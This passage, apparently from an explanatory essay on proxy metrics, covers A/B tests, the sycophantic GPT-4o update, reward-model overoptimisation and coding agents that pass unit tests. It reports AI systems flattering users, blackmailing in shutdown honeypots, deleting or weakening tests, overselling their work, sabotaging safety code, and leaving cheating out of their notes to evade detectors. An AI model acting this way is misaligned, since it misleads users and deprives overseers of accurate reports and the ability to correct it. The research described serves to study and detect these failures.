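To find a better proxy, a platform could survey a random sample of users in every A/B test and apply the methods above with the survey answers as the north star metric. The answers would be scarce and noisy, but the methods were designed for such data. Chatbot developers go further and train directly on user ratings, which makes any bias in the ratings more serious.

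### Changes unlike any in the record

All of these methods assume that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They found no significant evidence against it in their data, but warn that their method may fail where conditions shift quickly.

In medicine, one proxy's good record did not last. Buyse and colleagues report that in ten early trials for advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. By then doctors had more effective drugs to give after the disease progressed, so the first treatment had less influence on how long patients lived.

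The streaming service could have a similar problem without any change in the outside world. Suppose its past tests all changed the order of recommendations. Better ordering helps people find films they enjoy, so clicks and renewals rise together. When a team then tries sensational titles, clicks rise for a different reason, and the team can learn almost nothing about what will happen to renewals from hundreds of past tests on ordering. Blending would protect the company only if the new test were large enough to detect a fall in renewals.

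Using the proxy may lead to changes unlike those tested before, because teams start looking for ideas that raise it. Pursuing a proxy harder can still work. Zito and colleagues fed several metrics that correlated with the north star directly into their company's machine-learning systems, and report that this led to launches that improved the long-term experience. But training a system on a metric optimises it far harder than a team of engineers does, and is more likely to produce a change that past tests never covered.

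*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers (2026)* proposes checking whether a surrogate would still point in the right direction under a range of altered conditions. This should help with moderate changes if the analyst chooses a wide enough range.

Companies can also keep measuring the goal. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and recommend a holdback, a random group of users who receive none of the changes chosen using the proxy. If the proxy works, other users should do better than this group on the north star over the long run. The holdback tests the proxy on the changes it was used to choose, but it reveals a mistake only after most users have experienced its effects.

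A quicker check is to make the product worse on purpose for a few users and see whether the metric falls. Zito and colleagues consider this reasonable but hard to do at scale. Bing's bug was an accidental test of this kind, and it was enough to show that queries and revenue were unreliable metrics on their own.

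## Chatbots: user approval as a proxy for helpfulness

Online companies mostly use a proxy to choose between versions of a product they have already built. Chatbot developers also use one to build the product, because training changes the chatbot in whatever way raises its score on the proxy. An error in that score therefore affects how the chatbot behaves, as well as which version the company releases.

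### How ratings become a training target

The ratings behind a reward model are often choices between two answers to the same question. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula linking scores to choices is

P(a reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points more should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices reviewers made are as likely as possible under this formula. Only the difference between two scores has meaning, so a developer cannot tell from a reward of 3 whether an answer is good, whereas a proxy means test (PMT) predicts an amount of money.

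Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot's higher-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score for ChatGPT combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them.

The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan.

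| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| User approval | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on approval | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on approval | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Once approval has more than 30% of the weight, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers the candid answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

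On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can click under an answer. OpenAI had reason to think this signal was useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

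The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

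OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before the release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

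OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might cause, so they were unlikely to show that a model was too agreeable to ordinary users. The company had to decide whether to delay the release because of a few testers' impressions. It released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured thumbs-ups, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or better at pleasing people. The actuaries' test of the hospital software had a similar weakness.

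OpenAI monitored usage and feedback after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation: it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May adds that the changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not publish the weights or the results of training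 the same model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. A test for sycophancy should catch a repeat of this failure, but the next problem may be one nobody has thought to measure. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is more useful for catching such a problem, although testers' vague concerns will also delay some good models.

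### The 2022 experiments on reward models

The problem with GPT-4o was a measurement gap, because users' approval is not the same as helpfulness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used models from the GPT-3 generation to measure the harm a prediction gap does when training exploits the reward model's mistakes.

Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and recorded how its gold score changed.

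They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, so the chatbot itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from those the chatbot originally gave, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

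With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gains in gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. Both depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

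Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, and that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*. (These values are invented. The real proxy scores rose roughly, but not exactly, in a straight line.)

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
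| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Quality is highest with about 147 answers to choose from. With more, the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress. The answer chosen from 60,000 is worse than the one chosen from 10.

Gao and his co-authors attribute the early gap between proxy score and quality to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the extremal form, because under their assumptions noise alone would never make quality fall.

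One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer by proxy score was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for a single question are too noisy to follow the average curve, but the last result also suggests that the gold model scored riddles imperfectly.

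The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. In an explanatory post, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach a distance of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Distances for the two methods are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning moves further for the same improvement.

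Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot gave better answers to begin with but did not exploit the proxy more. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original answers was no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

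They also calculated what would happen if a developer collected fresh ratings and trained a new reward model *k* times along the way. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final quality rises by

β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, though the researchers calculated this and did not test it. New ratings correct the reward model on the answers the chatbot has started to give, much as new surveys would keep a PMT up to date.

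### How later work changes the curves

Some newer methods adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

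The 2022 experiments found no clear rule for how much the amount of rating data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

A developer with little data gains nothing by allowing *K* to exceed roughly log *M*, and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In this simple form, increasing *M* from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the distance worth moving but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

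The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gain as the data grew when the gold model's choices were free of noise, and about 95–96% when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because for the smallest proxy a curve based on log *M* without the square root fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%). The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a chatbot, so the rule still needs a test with real training and human ratings.

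All three studies use another model to judge quality. If that model scored flattering answers too highly, the proxy would learn to do the same, and the proxy's score and the judge's score would rise together. To detect a failure like GPT-4o's, a developer needs a measure that does not share the bias of the ratings.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Once developers train on a measure, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a flawed model may have learned to pass. This is a reason to keep some measures for testing only. But training on a measure may also make the model more likely to be sound, so developers have to weigh the two effects. The figures below are invented.

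| | Measure kept for testing | Measure used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produce a sound model | 20% | 50% |
| Sound models that pass | 90% | 95% |
| Flawed models that pass | 10% | 80% |
| All models that pass | 26% | 87.5% |
| Passing models that are sound | 69% | 54% |

A developer who can keep trying until a model passes should hold the measure back, because 69% of the passing models would be sound. This would take about four attempts on average. If the developer can make only one attempt and will release the model whether or not it passes, the chance of a sound model is 20% if the developer holds the measure back and 50% if it trains on the measure. If the developer can make several attempts but must release the last model when all of them fail, holding the measure back is better only with at least five attempts.

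Training on the measure can be the better choice even with unlimited attempts. If it raised the share of sound models to 70% and left the pass rates in the table unchanged, 73% of the passing models would be sound.

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent. In practice the attempts use similar methods and data, so several failures in a row suggest that the whole approach is poor. A developer who keeps a measure for testing can use those failures to decide which methods to abandon, and this may be more useful than finding one model that happens to pass.

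A developer can also train on some measures and hold back others to check the result, as medical researchers can predict one sign of illness and check the predictions against another. The held-back measure must differ enough from the training data to show when a model has improved only on what it was trained on. An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how easily a held-back measure can mislead when it is too similar to the training data.

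### When training on the test improves only the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of honeypot.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on answers in which an AI behaved well. In another version, they prompted the AI that wrote the answers to also explain its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a quite different dataset, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the size of the datasets in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

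| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two methods worked equally well on the honeypots, but not on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. A company that trained on such cases and relied on the honeypots would have thought it had solved a general problem when it had mostly fixed one kind of situation. The honeypots could no longer have revealed the mistake, because the model had been trained on similar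 cases.

The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19%. The researchers had also tried using the company's existing reward model to select good answers to the honeypot cases, but this worked even worse than the method that left misbehaviour at 15%. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, judged poorly in such unfamiliar situations.

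The separate audit makes this better evidence than most reports of improved test scores. But Anthropic tested its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that both tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave. The researchers also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, which puts some optimisation pressure on the test even when the training data look nothing like it. Choosing among a few dozen datasets applies far less pressure than training on cases like those in the test, but many rounds of it could also make the honeypots less informative.

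### OpenAI's change of written target

A developer also has to describe the goal its measures should capture. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but the company had no test for sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the update as a breach of the Model Spec.

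According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the detailed February 2025 version described a warm and empathetic default style and gave guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points or code snippets. On 29 October 2026 the company published a revision built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of the style guidance and added a section on how models should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want.

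In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users is basically unchanged, as are the strictest prohibitions. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help a model with hard cases. He also regrets the loss of instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he considers more than matters of style.

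The revision does state the problem with user approval more directly. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks the model to consider how a user might respond after learning more or thinking longer. It also forbids the opposite mistake of deciding for users what they "really" want. If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

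This is probably a better description of helpfulness, but it is harder to measure because somebody has to judge whether an answer served the user's intentions. A program can't do that as easily as it can check for bullet points, and a thumbs-up recorded a few seconds after the answer is poor evidence. OpenAI could ask a sample of users a week later whether the advice had helped, and keep some of those replies out of training. The replies would be slow and incomplete, and some people would still be grateful for bad advice, but they would reflect the stated goal better than a thumbs-up does.

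A changing target is also a reason not to build every preference into training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that under certain conditions it is better to train a model to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. Suppose a model can distinguish a 30% risk from a 70% risk, but training for one preference makes it report 50% for both. No later rule can then separate the two cases. Building preferences into training can still be better when users would find them too difficult to apply correctly. Gans also finds that training on human feedback helps when the goal is stable and the reward matches it.

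OpenAI partly follows this approach, since most of the rules in the new document are defaults that users and developers can change. But it still has to train its models to understand and apply the five values. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI is testing new methods for this and admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

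## Coding agents: passing tests as a proxy for useful software

A person has to judge whether a chatbot's advice was good, and that often takes time. Code is easier to check because a developer can run it. Programmers have long written unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. AI companies now use these tests to train coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit a project by themselves. The agent receives a reward if the edited project passes the tests.

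Tests cost little to run and need no reviewer, and two people who run the same test will rarely disagree about the result. But they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and tests its software on orders of $50 and $100. A program that takes $10 off every order of $100 or more passes both tests, but charges $390 for a $400 order that should cost $360. A correct program can also fail, for example if the tests call a function named "discount" and the programmer named it "reduced_price".

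A test suite can make both of the errors that auditors count in a proxy means test. It accepts some bad code (inclusion error) and rejects some good code (exclusion error). It also doesn't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether anyone wanted the feature.

### Good code that the tests reject

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for coding agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and passes if its fix satisfies the unit tests. It never sees those tests, which come from the human programmers' original fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unfair tests.

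In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

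The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving, which are the most likely to have bad tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 are all sound. An agent that never guessed an unstated requirement could then score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Some agents did meet the unstated requirements, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a required parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some of the problems. Unfair tests therefore favour a model that has seen the answers over one that works out a correct solution of its own.

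OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems, according to NeuronFeed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would help buyers see how much of a score to trust, though it would not make the tests fairer.

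### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

Accepting bad code does more damage in training, because the agent is then rewarded for it and learns to write more. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this error by having maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into a project, review 296 changes by five models. The four maintainers came from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

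The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the fault.

The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do. The reference measure is also uncertain. Maintainers accepted 68% of the changes that their own projects had once merged, so whether a maintainer would merge a change does not have a single right answer.

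METR found few exclusion errors. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. This result differs from OpenAI's audit partly because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while the maintainers checked whether the particular change it rejected was good. An agent's code can be wrong even when the test it fails is unfair. OpenAI had also picked out the problems most likely to be flawed, and METR's 27 problems are too few to give a precise rate.

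### How often agents take a shortcut

Most of the rejected changes were presumably honest attempts. But an agent can also pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by finding a copy of the solution, fitting its code to the expected answers or weakening the tests. Estimates of the share of passes obtained this way range from almost zero to more than a third.

An earlier METR study, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), examined o3 on two sets of tasks, one where it could see the scoring code and one where it generally could not. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real working sessions from a public collection and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the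 study. A language model checked each session for two behaviours: weakening tests or reviews without permission, and overselling, which means claiming more success than the work justified.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, scoring code visible (METR, 2025) | Attempts that involved cheating | 30.4% |
| o3, scoring code generally hidden (METR, 2025) | Attempts that involved cheating | 0.7% |
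| Cybersecurity puzzles (Kouremetis) | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| Public coding sessions (Zhang) | Sessions with severe weakening of checks | 1.9% |
| Public coding sessions (Zhang) | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions (Zhang) | The same two behaviours | 0.0% and 0.1% |

The puzzle figure is high partly because people have published solutions to such puzzles online, which is seldom true of private company code. Cheating still changes what the scores mean, because the average model passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% legitimately. It inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

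Zhang's figures are closer to everyday use, but they count only severe cases and do not measure test-passing directly. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The reason for the gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own is unclear, because the two sets may have involved different users, tasks and models.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents would still look for shortcuts when none existed. The problems were new and the environment contained no copy of the answer. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and some looked in increasingly obscure places. Gui argues that models learn this habit from training environments that leak their answers. That would explain the searching, but the behaviour of trained models cannot show where they learned it.

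The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Gui's results suggest testing this improvement on problems that the models cannot solve, because a model gains little by cheating on a problem it can easily solve.

### What else a model learns from cheating

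Rewarding a model for cheating on tests may teach it more than how to pass them. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training whose tests could be passed in those ways.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, and around the same time it began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made it behave well in chats but not in all of its work as an agent.

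When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. They suggest that rewarding a model for behaviour it has learned to classify as wrong teaches it to misbehave more generally, and that permission limits this learning to cheating on these tests. Because they taught the model about cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it, the experiment shows that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

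Kouremetis tested the opposite instruction, a ban on cheating, on models that had already been trained. A strict prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the system that ran the test. Neither instruction fixes the reward. Permitting cheating during training limits what else the model learns but leaves its code just as bad, and some models still cheat when a prompt forbids it during use.

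### Hidden tests and written criteria

Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to fit its code to the expected answers. METR's two rates for o3 suggest that this helps a lot, although the two sets of tasks differed in other ways. But hiding tests also increases exclusion error, because a hidden test can check for a requirement that nobody told the agent about, as many did in SWE-bench Verified. Hiding tests also works less well in training, where agents can learn from many scored attempts.

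Another repair is to grade more than whether the code works. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers of open-source projects to write down what they would require before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks, each of which took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. Ordinary tests check whether the change works, other checks limit which files it may touch, and a language model judges readability and style. The agent must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the original, faulty code to show that they can detect the fault. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

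Each author then tested the grading for both kinds of error. To find inclusion errors, the author posed as a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to pass with a bad solution. To find exclusion errors, the author wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one and checked whether it passed. The procedure is sensible and would suit most proxies, but it finds only the faults the author thinks of.

The published evidence that FrontierCode worked is less clear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that it has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. False positives are bad code that passes, but misclassification errors also include good code that fails. A stricter benchmark could easily pass less bad code while failing more good code.

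Written criteria also reflect the tastes of whoever writes them. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would have seen the same text, but the change scored zero because redirecting warnings later would separate the first line from the rest. The maintainer had a real reason to reject it, but another maintainer might have merged the change. The language model that judges style also adds a prediction gap, since its verdicts only approximate the maintainer's.

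Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with 43% more essential requirements and model solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

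This comes close to testing for behaviour that the description leaves out, which OpenAI's auditors called a flaw. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have worked out the requirement from the project. A programmer can find a second copy of a bug by reading the code, but could not know that a test also covered two unrelated faults. Many cases will fall in between, where the score depends on what the maintainer considers obvious.

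Cognition also trains its own models, including SWE-2. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company used the previous version of the benchmark to promote the model. It built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
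| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

SWE-2's score fell by more than half on the new version. The last row of the table makes it less likely that this happened because Cognition had fitted the model to its own benchmark. Kimi K3 lost an even larger share of its score, and Cognition's training gave SWE-2 an advantage over it of 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. But Cognition wrote both versions, so the comparison cannot reveal a bias that they share. Cognition also keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which makes it harder to provide the kind of audit trail that Ganhotra wants.

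### Cheap detectors

Developers can also keep the tests and check for cheating separately. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives a score of zero to any FrontierCode attempt in which a set of rules and a language model detect forbidden access to the solution. Running a large model over the record of every attempt takes a lot of compute in training, where there may be millions of attempts.

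Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a tiny model on a laptop to detect cheating for roughly a ten-thousandth of the price of using large language models. With 5% of honest attempts wrongly flagged in each case, the tiny model caught 83% of cheating attempts and the large language models caught 71%.

The detector's usefulness depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions involve cheating, close to the rate for each severe behaviour in the public sessions. The detector would catch about 17 of them but also flag 49 honest sessions, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. If a third of attempts involved cheating, almost nine in ten alarms would be correct. The detector is therefore better suited to choosing which sessions a person should read than to deducting marks automatically.

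The detector also relies heavily on what agents write about their own work. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, it caught only 9% of the cheating. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. All the cheating in the data came from agents told to cheat, and the most obvious references were edited out afterwards. An agent that cheats without being told to may write about it differently or not at all. A developer who also used the detector as a training signal would probably teach agents to leave the evidence out of their notes.

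### From code to software that people use

The goal is software that people find useful, which even a perfect grader of code changes would not measure directly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

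| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, which cannot release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

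The economists attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. A simplified version of their model has one stage, where *x* is the amount of code and *h* is the human work on it:

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate that code and human work are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.25), but the equal weights are invented. If code (*x*) and human work (*h*) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *x* to 2.8 while *h* stays at 1 increases output by 24%, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%.

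This explanation does not depend on agents gaming tests. But the two problems may be connected, because a change that passes the tests and still needs rework takes up reviewers' time, which is already scarce. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, so they cannot tell from their data how much of the lost output comes from bad code. The study is also observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers found no such pattern in the weeks before adoption, and they checked their method on tools without AI.

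The number of apps released is also a proxy for useful software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally increased from 2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or people had not discovered them yet.

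## When optimising a proxy harms the goal: the formal results

Test suites, thumbs-up ratings and cost predictions each left out part of what their designers wanted, and the resulting harm ranged from very little to serious. Several theorems give conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must do harm or cannot do harm. Nobody checked whether these conditions held in the earlier cases, so we can only infer whether a theorem applies to a given case.

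### Leaving out something the designer values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up a shared, limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum level, and the agent raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

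If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could reduce a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and raise its proxy score.

Their example is a service that recommends content. In a simplified version, the designer values engagement and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the two, but the proxy is engagement alone. Because users have limited attention, the squares of engagement and well-being can add up to at most 50.

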